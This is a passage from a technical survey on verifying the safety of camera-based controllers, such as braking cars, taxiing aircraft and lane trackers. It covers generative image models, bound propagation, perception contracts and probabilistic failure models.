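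$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{ctrl}},$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the weighted image error, $L_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the error in the action, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The second loss makes a large difference on MountainCar, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Without this loss, the generated images look accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.0023, but the actions are off by 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding it with $\lambda = 0.1$ raises the image error slightly to 0.0029 but reduces the action error to 0.018. The car's deviation from its path with the real camera falls from 3.05% to 0.07% of the state range.

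With $\lambda = 100$, the images are about five times less accurate than with $\lambda = 0.1$, but the paths still agree. The lower accuracy doesn't matter for a proof about this one controller, because the image affects the car only through the controller's action. But the generator is fitted to that controller rather than to the camera, so a new controller would need a new generator.

### Four control tasks

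Geng and colleagues tested the model on four tasks of 20 steps each and compared it with a cGAN that has two latent variables. They measure how safely a run meets its requirement by a margin called robustness. For braking, where the car must neither hit the vehicle ahead nor stop more than 3.5 m short of it, the margin is

$$\rho = \min\big(\min_t d_t,\; 3.5 - d_T\big),$$

with $d_t$ as the distance at step $t$ and $d_T$ as the final distance. A car that stops 2 m away without ever having been closer has a margin of 1.5. A verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on the margin for all starting states in a cell. If both are positive, the cell is proved; if both are negative, it is refuted. The narrower this robustness interval, the more cells the verifier can settle.

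| Task | Requirement | Action error, cGAN | Action error, world model | Interval width, cGAN | Interval width, world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | pole leans at most 12° | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| MountainCar | car reaches the hilltop | 0.311 | 0.018 | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | pendulum swings to within 0.15 radians of upright | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking | car stops in the last 3.5 m | 0.123 | 0.025 | 1.832 | 0.477 |

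The widths are averages over ten starting boxes per task. With the world model, they are 69 times smaller on CartPole and 1.9 to 3.8 times smaller on the other three tasks.

Geng and colleagues tested how much of the remaining overestimate in the reachable set comes from bounding the generator and controller rather than from the equations of motion. They replaced the computed range of actions with a range sampled on a dense grid and measured how much the set shrank. Bounding the generator and controller caused 36 to 62% of the overestimate for boxes with sides 1% as long as the starting set's, and 83 to 96% for boxes with sides 10% as long. For braking, backward CROWN gave tighter bounds, with intervals 0.231 wide instead of 0.624, but took 98 seconds per box instead of 2.

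### Mixed cells and loose cells

The program checks a whole set of starting states by bounding the margin for one cell at a time and splitting any cell whose interval contains zero. The best way to split a cell depends on whether it contains both safe and unsafe starting states or merely has loose bounds.

The bounds alone can't distinguish the two cases, so Geng and colleagues run 1,000 simulations in advance and fit a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the margin at untested states and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. If the predicted margin changes sign within a cell, the program treats the cell as mixed. It then cuts across the predicted boundary by splitting the cell along the variable with which the predicted margin changes most.

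The program treats every other unresolved cell as loose. In such a cell, the predicted margin gives no information about where the slack comes from. The program tentatively halves the cell along each variable $j$ in turn, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the actions:

$$S_j = \sum_t \big|\,C(G(s_t^{(1)})) - C(G(s_t^{(2)}))\,\big|.$$

It then splits the variable with the largest $S_j$. Geng and colleagues call this action-guided splitting.

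CartPole shows why one rule can't serve both purposes. The cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up for 20 steps, so a program that always used the boundary rule split the speed in only 6% of its cuts. But speed changes the cart's position in every later image, which loosens the bounds on every later action, so action-guided splitting chose it in 34% of cuts.

The table shows how much of the starting set was still unresolved after 800 seconds, in versions of two tasks with four state variables.

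| Splitting rule | CartPole | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every variable | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| Halve the widest variable | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| Always cut across the predicted boundary | 63.36% | 60.96% |
| Split the variable that most affects the current action | 86.11% | 83.25% |
| Action-guided | 8.18% | 55.55% |

Part of the improvement on CartPole comes from splitting one variable at a time rather than all four. Halving all four creates 16 new cells each time, while halving only the widest reduces the unresolved share to 17.94%. The rest of the improvement comes from the choice of variable. With two state variables, action-guided splitting was about as good as the best simple rule. In the braking task, more than half of the set stayed unresolved, although about 80% of sampled starting states meet the requirement.

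The Gaussian process affects only the order and position of the cuts. Every verdict comes from sound bounds, so a poor prediction wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

### A generator with the sun as an input

Akinwande and colleagues built their generator so that the state controls the geometry of the picture and the latent variables control its appearance. The state first passes through layers that enlarge it step by step into a set of feature maps, which are intermediate pictures. The latent variables $z$ enter only near the end, where they rescale and shift each feature map $h$:

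$$h \;\mapsto\; (1 + \gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$ plus a constant, with a separate pair for each map. The generator applies this technique, called feature-wise linear modulation, to the last feature maps and again to the image just before the final activation function. Both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are zero at the start of training, so the network begins as a generator without latent variables and then learns the effect of light.

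All pixels of a map get the same factor, which suits changes in overall brightness better than shadows. The maps depend only on the state, so the generator can fade a shadow in or out but can do little to lengthen it as the sun sinks.

A verifier can bound most of the generator with standard methods. The exception is the product of the factor $k = 1 + \gamma(z)$ and the feature value $h$, since both vary. If $k$ lies between $\underline{k}$ and $\overline{k}$ and $h$ between $\underline{h}$ and $\overline{h}$, then $(k - \underline{k})(h - \underline{h})$ can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear lower bound:

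$$kh \;\ge\; \underline{k}\,h + \underline{h}\,k - \underline{k}\,\underline{h}.$$

The other three combinations of end points give another lower bound and two upper bounds. The four bounds together form the McCormick relaxation, which dates from 1976. Its largest error is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges. With $k$ between 0.8 and 1.2 and $h$ between 0.4 and 0.6, that is $0.4 \times 0.2 / 4 = 0.02$. Smaller cells narrow the range of $h$, so they reduce this error even when the lighting range stays the same.

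Akinwande and colleagues also chose other layers with the verifier in mind. They use batch normalisation, which is a fixed rescaling once training is over, instead of the layer normalisation used in many image generators. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input, and verifiers bound such divisions loosely.

The dataset for the colour version contains 13,056 frames from 240 simulated approaches to an obstacle in CARLA, and 150 of these approaches were used for training. The sun's altitude was between 0 and 90 degrees and stayed constant during each approach. The network has 28,591 parameters and took about 30 seconds to train. The training loss does not depend on the controller, so the same generator can be used with different controllers.

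### Searching forwards and backwards

The verification procedure starts with the method that needs the least computation and passes unresolved cells on to methods that need more. It first attempts falsification, using 5,000 random runs per cell and a more targeted search. If a run ends in a collision, the program repeats it in higher precision before marking the cell as refuted.

Forward analysis then computes a box of possible states after each step. If the result is too loose, the program tunes the slopes of the linear bounds and splits the cell into up to 6 by 6 parts, or 12 by 12 for three of the greyscale cells. The method builds on *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which encloses nonlinear equations of motion between two planes. Each plane's slope is chosen freely, and the plane is then shifted until it lies on the correct side of every point of an existing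 enclosure. Bound propagation can handle these planes like a relaxed ReLU, so a single calculation covers the controller and the dynamics. The braking equations are linear and don't need these planes, but the taxiing equations would because they contain a tangent.

Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps into one calculation, as Cai and colleagues did. It settled only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it helps so little.

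Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes the states that could lead to it. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how to combine this with forward analysis by dividing a run of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the starting set and $B$ backward steps from the unsafe set. If the two computed sets don't overlap, no such run leads from the starting set to the unsafe set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms for computing these backward sets when the controller receives the state directly, and the braking study extends the idea to images.

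In a braking example, the car slows at 2.53 m/s² even if the controller never brakes. Suppose forward analysis has shown that after some steps the car is at least 9 m away and moving at no more than 6 m/s. Even without braking, it would stop within about $6^2/(2 \times 2.53) \approx 7.1$ m, so it can't collide. The verifier can therefore skip the remaining two seconds or so, in which the forward boxes would only get looser.

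### How many proofs depend on the images

For the greyscale braking benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues used the noise-driven generator that Cai and colleagues released. They settled all 10,000 cells at 20 images per second, including 3,868 that were previously unresolved. For the colour benchmark, they used their own world model.

| | Greyscale, cGAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
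| Proved by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved after tuning and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Total proved | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The car's weakest and strongest deceleration help to interpret these totals. Akinwande and colleagues read the constants from the released network. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. (The much smaller numbers printed by Cai and colleagues match these if speed is a fraction of 30 m/s and time is in steps, since $0.0042 \times 30 / 0.05 = 2.52$.)

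With these constants, a car that never brakes still stops in time from every state in about 3,776 of the 10,000 cells, so proofs for these cells don't need a camera model. The count may be off by a few because the constants are rounded. Backward analysis proved 3,774 greyscale cells, which suggests that it proved almost exactly the cells where the images make no difference. They include all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved at this image rate.

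At the other extreme, about 3,310 cells contain a state from which even immediate full braking comes too late. In the remaining cells, roughly 2,900, the result depends on how the controller responds to its images. On the greyscale benchmark, the new procedure proved about 2,760 of these and refuted about 150. The earlier method had apparently proved none of them.

The colour result looks less complete by the same measure. Akinwande and colleagues report that they resolved over 80% of the state space. If their 4,677 proved cells include all those that are safe without braking, they proved only about 900 of the 2,900 cells whose safety depends on the controller, and 1,825 are still open. Of the open cells, 1,822 are open only because the procedure has not yet analysed them. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

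They say the colour benchmark has no earlier results, which is true only at 20 images per second. Cai and colleagues had already proved 5,707 colour cells at 10 images per second, with a different generator and an attention-based controller.

Rounding errors also limit both results. The procedure computes its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and makes the final comparisons in 64-bit arithmetic. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds remain sound given the software's rounding errors.

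### Fidelity compared with the GANs

Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with frames they had held back from training their own models. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference between corresponding pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and is 1 for identical images.

| Benchmark | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
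|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | original GAN, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | smaller GAN used for the proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | cGAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | world model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
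| Braking, colour | world model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The small models perform better in every comparison, and model size matters a great deal for verification. The verification problem for the colour GAN did not fit into the memory of an H100 graphics processor.

But the test favours the world models, because the colour model received the sun's true altitude for each frame, while the GANs had their latent variables fixed at the centre of the range. A GAN that could reproduce the lighting exactly with some other latent value would still score badly. Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for the closest image the generator could produce. The GANs' training data is also unpublished, so the braking GANs may have been trained on differently rendered scenes.

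RMSE itself also favours a network trained to minimise pixel error. From the same offset and heading, a dash of the runway centreline is sometimes in view and sometimes not. Such a network may draw a faint dash as a compromise, which has a lower RMSE than a sharp dash drawn where the real image has none. A low RMSE therefore doesn't show that a generator covers both cases. On taxiing, the smaller GAN had an advantage of its own, because the data behind it included the test frames, but its error was still higher.

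Of the three benchmarks, only the colour braking model has a physical latent variable. The complete greyscale proof still relies on random noise, limited to the narrow range that Cai and colleagues chose.

### The price of attention layers

For the colour proof, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the released perception network, which contains attention layers, with a convolutional one. An attention layer weights each part of the image by how strongly it relates to the others. It computes these weights by multiplying quantities that both depend on the image and dividing by a sum of exponentials, so its bounds loosen more quickly than those of a convolutional layer.

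They measured the cost by giving three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each, starting from the same block of 100 cells.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Minutes per cell | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 | 0.383 m |
| Released size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 | 0.166 m |

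The convolutional network finished the block and continued with other cells. The two small networks are almost equal in size and accuracy, so the attention layers roughly double the verification time. Making the network 15 times larger multiplies the time by another factor of five. The large network is also the most accurate, with less than half the distance error of the others. An engineer who chooses the network that is easiest to verify therefore gives up accuracy.

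### Do latent variables help or hurt?

Geng and colleagues argue that latent variables widen the image set far beyond what the camera produces. This is probably true on their benchmarks, because CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum come from Gym, a collection of simple simulations that always draws the same picture for the same state. Any change the latent variables cause in the picture is therefore an error of the generator. The reachable sets also stayed wide on the smallest starting boxes, as one would expect if the latent variables caused the width.

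The experiment doesn't show that latent variables are harmful in general. When Geng and colleagues removed them, they also replaced adversarial training with direct comparison of images, so either change could have narrowed the intervals. A fair test would verify the same cells with two generators that differ only in the latent variable, but neither group reports one. And when real pictures from the same state differ, as they do in taxiing, the image set should be wider. Katz and colleagues introduced their latent variables mainly to represent the position along the runway, and with it the dashes of the centreline. One of their failed generators produced only the gaps between the dashes, so a proof with it would not have covered any picture with a dash.

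Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic generator has no variation to verify. This is true of appearance, since the generator produces only one image for each state. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting. Their proofs do cover variation in braking conditions, because the four-variable braking task includes a range of brake strengths and base decelerations to represent worn brakes and different road surfaces.

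A proof can include latent variables and still cover little variation, as the greyscale proof does with its narrow noise range. The colour proof covers the whole range of sun altitudes, which an engineer can state in degrees. But it does not cover changes in other conditions, such as the sun's direction, clouds, rain or a different vehicle ahead.

### A sun that jumps between frames

The sun stayed fixed during each training approach, but the verifier lets its altitude change freely at every step. The proof therefore includes runs in which the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith in a twentieth of a second. The real sun moves at most 0.05 degrees in the 12 seconds a run can last. As with the changing sky in the taxiing proof, these extra runs don't weaken the result, but they can make it impossible to prove that a safe system is safe.

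Whether they do depends on the controller. Suppose a steering controller overcorrects, so that each step turns an error $x$ into

$$x' = -0.5\,x + w,$$

where $w$ depends on the light and lies between −1 and 1 m. If the vehicle starts in the middle and the light stays constant, the error never exceeds 1 m. If the light alternates so that $w$ switches between 1 and −1, the error grows from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 m and approaches 2 m. With 1.2 m of room on each side, the vehicle is safe in any constant light, but a verifier that lets the light alternate can't prove it.

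Braking is less sensitive to this because weaker braking never makes a collision less likely. If the same sun altitude causes the weakest braking at every distance, the worst run has a constant sun, and letting the altitude vary doesn't change the result. If the worst altitude changes with distance, the verifier combines the weakest braking at different altitudes into a run that could not happen under a constant sun. Refutations can also depend on such runs. At most about 190 of the 3,498 colour cells may fail only when the sun jumps, since the rest contain states from which no braking could prevent a collision.

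A verifier can rule out jumps in the sun's altitude by treating it as a state variable that never changes, $z' = z$. Geng and colleagues already do this for brake strength and base deceleration. This adds a dimension to the state space, so cutting the altitude into ten bands of 9 degrees would turn 10,000 cells into 100,000, and the sun could still jump within its band. But each band would be easier to verify than the full range, and the result would show, for each band, the distances and speeds from which the car stops in time.

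## Guarantees estimated from labelled images

Analysing the closed loop requires knowing only which estimates the perception network may return in each state. Several groups therefore learn this relation from images labelled with the true state, and leave the images themselves out of the model.

Here the part $C$ of the loop formula consists of the perception network $h$ and the controller $g$. A perception contract assigns to every true state $s$ a set $M(s)$ of permitted estimates, and it comes with two obligations. The network has to conform to the contract,

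$$h(P(s,e)) \in M(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in I,\ e \in E,$$

and the contract has to be safe,

$$f(s, g(z)) \in I \quad \text{for every } s \in I,\ z \in M(s).$$

Here $I$ is a set of states that contains all starting states and no forbidden ones. If both conditions hold, every step from a state in $I$ ends in $I$, so the system never reaches a forbidden state.

The safety condition contains no images, so ordinary verification tools can prove it. The conformance condition contains the camera $P$, so engineers can only test it on data. A larger $M(s)$ makes the conformance condition easier to satisfy but the safety condition harder to satisfy.

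### Fitting a contract to a lane tracker and a farm robot

Hsieh, Li and colleagues built such contracts for two vehicles in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022). One is a simulated electric car that drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. LaneNet, a widely used lane detector, finds the lane markings in colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. Further code computes the car's distance from the lane's centre and its heading error from the markings, and the controller steers ten times a second.

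They cut the states within 1.2 m and 15 degrees of the ideal position into cells and gave each cell a contract of the form

$$M(s) = \{\, z : \lVert z - (A\,m(s) + b) \rVert \le r \,\},$$

where $m(s)$ is the true distance and heading error. Linear regression on labelled images determines $A$ and $b$, so the centre of the set follows any systematic bias of the network. The radius $r$ depends only on safety. An optimiser searches for the estimate closest to the centre that would make the controller violate the requirement, and the radius stops just short of it.

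The contract is therefore safe by construction. Hsieh and colleagues used the data only to measure the share of test images on which the network satisfies the contract, which they call the precision. They also used the program verifier CBMC to confirm safety on the controller's C code.

The test images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division, into 160 cells, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. Precision rose further when the test images showed only two-lane roads, because the estimates then varied less. The light varied in both tests, so this comparison shows only the effect of the road.

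Precision was close to zero where the car was centred and aligned, its safest position. The requirement was that the tracking error never grow, and a car with almost no error can meet it only if its estimates are almost perfect. When Hsieh and colleagues instead required the error to stay below a fixed limit, precision recovered at the centre but stayed low in two corners of the grid, which contain the states that are actually unsafe.

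The other vehicle is a robot that drives between rows of crops and hits the plants if it strays more than 38 cm from the middle. Its perception network, a ResNet-18, processed images of five kinds of field, three with corn at different stages of growth and two with tobacco at different stages. As with the car, precision was low near the ideal position and higher with smaller cells.

With 300 images per cell and 90% confidence, the true precision may be up to 0.062 lower than the measured one. This margin comes from almost the same formula that Ma and colleagues use for sampled starting states. Even if all 300 images satisfy the contract, the guaranteed precision is only 93.8%. At ten images a second, and with independent errors, the chance that at least one image violates the contract within ten seconds could then be as high as 99.8%. The car may still be safe if that happens, but the proof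 no longer covers the run. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the precision as a probability that the system is safe.

### Deriving the weakest condition from the controller

Assumption generation, which Mitra and colleagues describe in their survey, needs no images at all. It allows the network to return any estimate and then rules out only those that lead to a failure. For a set of states $W$, the permitted estimates are

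$$A(s) = \{\, z : f(s, g(z)) \in W \,\}.$$

The program starts with $W$ as the set of all states that are not forbidden. It removes every state for which $A(s)$ is empty and repeats this until nothing changes. The result is the weakest sufficient condition, because any estimate outside $A(s)$ takes the system to a state from which no later estimates can keep it out of the forbidden states.

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates such a condition with a small model of Boeing's taxiing system. The model divides the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into three ranges (left, straight and right), which gives 15 states. The controller turns left, turns right or goes straight. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

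Applying the procedure by hand to their published rules gives the following condition. The same holds with left and right exchanged.

| True state | Actions the estimate may cause |
|---|---|
| Pointing straight, not in an outer strip | any |
| Pointing straight, far left | straight or right |
| Pointing left, not far left | straight or right |
| Pointing left, far left | right only |

Of the 225 combinations of a true state and an estimate, 155 satisfy the condition. Only 15 of these are correct estimates, so the network can be wrong in 140 ways without causing a failure. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of safety here. Safety depends on whether, and how often, the network makes one of the 70 harmful errors.

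### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

TaxiNet, the perception network in this system, does make harmful errors, so a proof that the aircraft never fails is impossible in this model. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the probability of failure instead. Boeing gave them 11,108 labelled images, and they counted how often each true class led to each estimate. The table of these counts is called a confusion matrix. For the heading, it is:

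| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability $\alpha(s, z)$ that the network estimates $z$ in state $s$. The network recognises a left heading 95.7% of the time but a right heading only 51.6%. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference. The network estimates the correct strip for 62% of the images.

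These probabilities replace the camera and the network. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the total probability of all estimates that cause this move:

$$\Pr(s \to s') = \sum_{z\,:\,f(s, g(z)) = s'} \alpha(s, z).$$

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The tool PRISM calculates the probability of failure within a given number of steps. This takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, however large the perception network is.

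Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. With the published probabilities, there is a 27% chance that it turns right unnecessarily and ends up right of the centre, pointing right. From there it has a 20% chance of going straight on, which takes it to the far right. It now has to turn left, but the estimate fails to make it do so about 20% of the time. Adding up the probabilities of all such paths by hand gives a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves and a 1.7% chance of turning too far.

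Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network will probably be wrong. They used decision-tree learning on 5,554 other images to find patterns of neuron values that accompany large errors. The guard rejects 17.9% of the 11,108 images, and the system takes another picture after each rejection. The network gives the correct heading class for 76% of the remaining images, compared with 70% of all the images. In the three-move calculation, the guard reduces the chance of leaving the taxiway from 0.9% to 0.4% and the chance of turning too far from 1.7% to 0.8%.

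These figures are calculated as if the measured frequencies were exact. A tool called FACT can calculate confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but within two hours it could finish only up to the three-move case. Even for that, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out every confusion that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left led to an estimate on the right, an error that can steer the aircraft off the taxiway. If the true rate of this error were 0.75%, a set of 398 independent images would still contain no such errors about 5% of the time.

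### Intervals instead of single probabilities

Using one probability for a whole class of states introduces error because the probability is only an estimate and because its true value may vary between states in the class. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) allows for both sources of error by giving each transition an interval of probabilities.

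Their example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake only while the object detector YOLO11 detects it. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval $[l, u]$ for the detection probability in each. To be 95% confident that every interval contains the true probability, they divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the bins. With 40 bins, each interval needs 99.875% confidence.

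They then fit a smooth curve to the detection rate over all distances and measure how much it changes within each bin. Adding this change $\delta$ on both sides gives the final interval,

$$[\,l - \delta,\; u + \delta\,].$$

PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision across all values in these intervals. Wide bins contain more images, which narrows $[l, u]$, but the detection rate changes more within them, which increases $\delta$.

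Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the simulator CARLA. They recorded 181,000 images in 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s, then ran 500 braking tests from 50 m at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of the braking tests, but even an unsafe car can be used to check whether the calculation predicts the risk correctly. For every bin width they tried, the calculated range contained the confidence interval for the measured risk. The result from a model with single probabilities never contained it, and without the added $\delta$ the ranges were correct only for narrow bins.

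The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this largely held in their tests and leave a theoretical analysis to future work. The intervals $[l, u]$ also assume independent images. A bin 5 m wide contains roughly 4,300 images, but they come from only 500 approaches, with about nine consecutive images from each. If the detector gave the same answer for all nine images from an approach, there would be only 500 independent results, and the intervals should be about three times as wide.

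### When errors come together

The Markov models above also assume independence during the run, drawing a new estimate for each image from the current state alone. But the cause of an error in one image, such as fog or a dirty lens, is usually still there in the next.

Suppose a network is wrong in 1% of images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 images is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

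Now suppose that 1% of runs take place in fog, where every estimate is wrong, and that all other estimates are correct. The error rate per image is still 1%, but only 1% of runs contain an error. If every run instead had exactly one error, the rate per image would again be 1%, but all runs would contain an error. The rate per image therefore shows only that between 1% and 100% of runs contain an error.

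Whether independence is a cautious assumption in the fog example depends on how many errors it takes to cause an accident. If the vehicle crashes only after ten wrong estimates in a row, independent errors would cause a crash in fewer than one in $10^{17}$ runs of 100 images, whereas with fog 1% of runs crash. Assuming independence also underestimates the risk for the braking car, because a single missed detection delays braking only slightly. If half of all cars are dark, and a detector misses every dark car but detects every light one, a Markov model gives a probability of 0.1% for ten misses in a row, but the true figure is 50%.

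The same assumption affects the run-time guard. In the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the system hands control to the pilot after ten rejected images in a row. If rejections are independent, the probability of this is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. If the guard rejects an image because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next nine as well, so the pilot would have to take over much more often than the model predicts.

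The simplifying assumption that conditions can change freely from image to image never invalidates a worst-case proof, such as the taxiing proof with its changing sky, but it can make a calculated probability too high or too low.

### Separate models for bright and dark images

One remedy is to build a separate model for each condition that persists during a run. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark sets. TaxiNet estimates the heading class correctly for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones.

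They define a scenario as a lighting condition that lasts for a fixed time, here 20 steps. If $\mathbf{P}_{\text{bright}}$ and $\mathbf{P}_{\text{dark}}$ are the tables of transition probabilities, and the vector $x$ gives the probability of each starting state, then the probabilities after a bright scenario followed by a dark one are

$$x\,\mathbf{P}_{\text{bright}}^{20}\,\mathbf{P}_{\text{dark}}^{20}.$$

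The program computes each power only once and can then combine scenarios in any order with very little extra work.

The table shows the probability of failure in two scenarios. In each column, the aircraft starts in the stated position with at least 90% probability, and the remaining probability goes to the worst states for that sequence. "Pooled" means every step draws an image from the whole dataset, as in the earlier model.

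| Light | Centred and straight | Near the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

In this case, the pooled figure is fairly close to the true average. The accuracies imply that about 57% of the images are dark. If each run stayed bright or dark throughout, in these proportions, at most about 33% of runs from the centred start would fail, compared with 30.7% in the pooled model. But dark runs fail about 18 times as often as bright ones, which the average doesn't show. The relevant figure is 3.0% for an airline that uses the system only in daylight and 55.1% for one that uses it in the dark.

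Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when nobody knows in what order the conditions will occur. They look for a condition $\varphi$ on the probabilities of the states that has two properties. If $\varphi$ holds before a scenario, the scenario fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and $\varphi$ holds again afterwards for the runs that have not failed. The probability of failure over $k$ scenarios in any order is then at most

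$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k.$$

In the paper's example, a scenario fails with a probability of 20% from one state and 10% from the other, and $\varphi$ limits the probability of each state to at most 70%. The worst mixture gives a failure probability of $0.7 \times 20\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 17\%$. The paper uses 15%, which is too low. With 17%, the probability that at least one of ten scenarios fails is at most about 84%. This bound holds for any order of the scenarios, but it grows quickly with their number and may be far above the true risk.

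Within each scenario, the images are still independent draws. Fog, rain and wet ground would each need their own labelled images, and any condition without its own scenario remains mixed in with the others.

### Error bounds for a whole run

Conformal prediction can avoid the assumption that images within a run are independent, provided that it treats the whole run as one observation. In its basic form, an engineer collects $n$ labelled images and sorts the errors of the estimates by size, from $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(n)}$. The bound is

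$$q = r_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The error on a new image is at most $q$ with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. With 500 images and $\alpha = 1\%$, for example, $q$ is the 496th smallest error. The errors can have any distribution, but the new image has to come from the same source as the others, so that any order of the $n + 1$ images is equally likely.

This bound covers one image. To cover all 100 images of a run with 99% probability, the engineer could set $\alpha$ to 0.01% for each image. The probabilities that the bound fails then add up to at most 1%, even if the errors are dependent. But at this level the formula requires at least 9,999 calibration images.

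It is usually better to record whole runs and keep only the largest error of each:

$$R = \max_t \lVert h(x_t) - m(s_t) \rVert.$$

Here $x_t$ is the image at step $t$ and $m(s_t)$ is the true value of the estimated quantities. With 99 runs, the largest value of $R$ is a bound that holds throughout a new run with at least 99% probability. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the method compares only complete runs.

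The bound also defines a perception contract, $M(s) = \{z : \lVert z - m(s) \rVert \le q\}$. If a verifier proves the system safe under this contract, a new run is safe with probability at least 99%. The runs must be independent and must use the same controller and the same mixture of starting states and conditions as later operation. A new controller may steer the vehicle to places where the network makes larger errors, so it needs new calibration runs.

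The 99% is an average over all conditions. If 1% of runs take place in fog, the system could crash in every one of them and the guarantee would still be true. A separate guarantee for fog would need at least 99 labelled runs in fog.

### Late layers as a middle way

Methods based on labelled images can handle much larger networks than proofs over image sets can. TaxiNet takes colour images with 216,000 values as input, whereas the network that Katz and colleagues verified takes 128 values. The methods usually need only the network's outputs. If the images come from a real camera, they also include tyre marks and reflections that nobody had to model. But a proof over an image set covers every image in the set, however rare, while an image that occurs once in 100,000 frames will probably be missing from a dataset of 11,108. Păsăreanu and colleagues call their result an average-case analysis,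 and it assumes that the images in operation follow the same distribution as the dataset.

Cheng and colleagues combine elements of both approaches in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They study a network from Audi that reads a picture of the road and returns the next point to drive to. They cut it into a large first part, which turns the image into a list of neuron values called features, and a small last part $T$, which turns the features into the output. Then they train a small classifier $\chi$ to recognise a condition from the features, for example that the road bends to the right. The verifier has to prove that

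$$T(v) \in B \quad \text{for every } v \in S \text{ with } \chi(v) = 1,$$

where $B$ contains all outputs except those that steer far to the left. The set $S$ comes from training images. It limits each feature to the range that occurred in training and also limits the differences between neighbouring features. A monitor checks during operation that the features stay within $S$.

The verifier only has to analyse the last few layers, so the size of the image hardly matters. The classifier serves as a specification network, except that it takes features as input instead of the image. Like an abstract image, $S$ contains spurious members, here combinations of features that no image produces.

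The proof does not cover images of a right-hand bend that the classifier fails to recognise. If such images make up a share $\gamma$ of all images, the guarantee holds for a share of at least $1 - \gamma$, provided the monitor raises no alarm. Engineers must estimate $\gamma$ from labelled images, so this part of the result again depends on the sampled distribution. If the classifier reports a bend where there is none, this only makes the proof harder.

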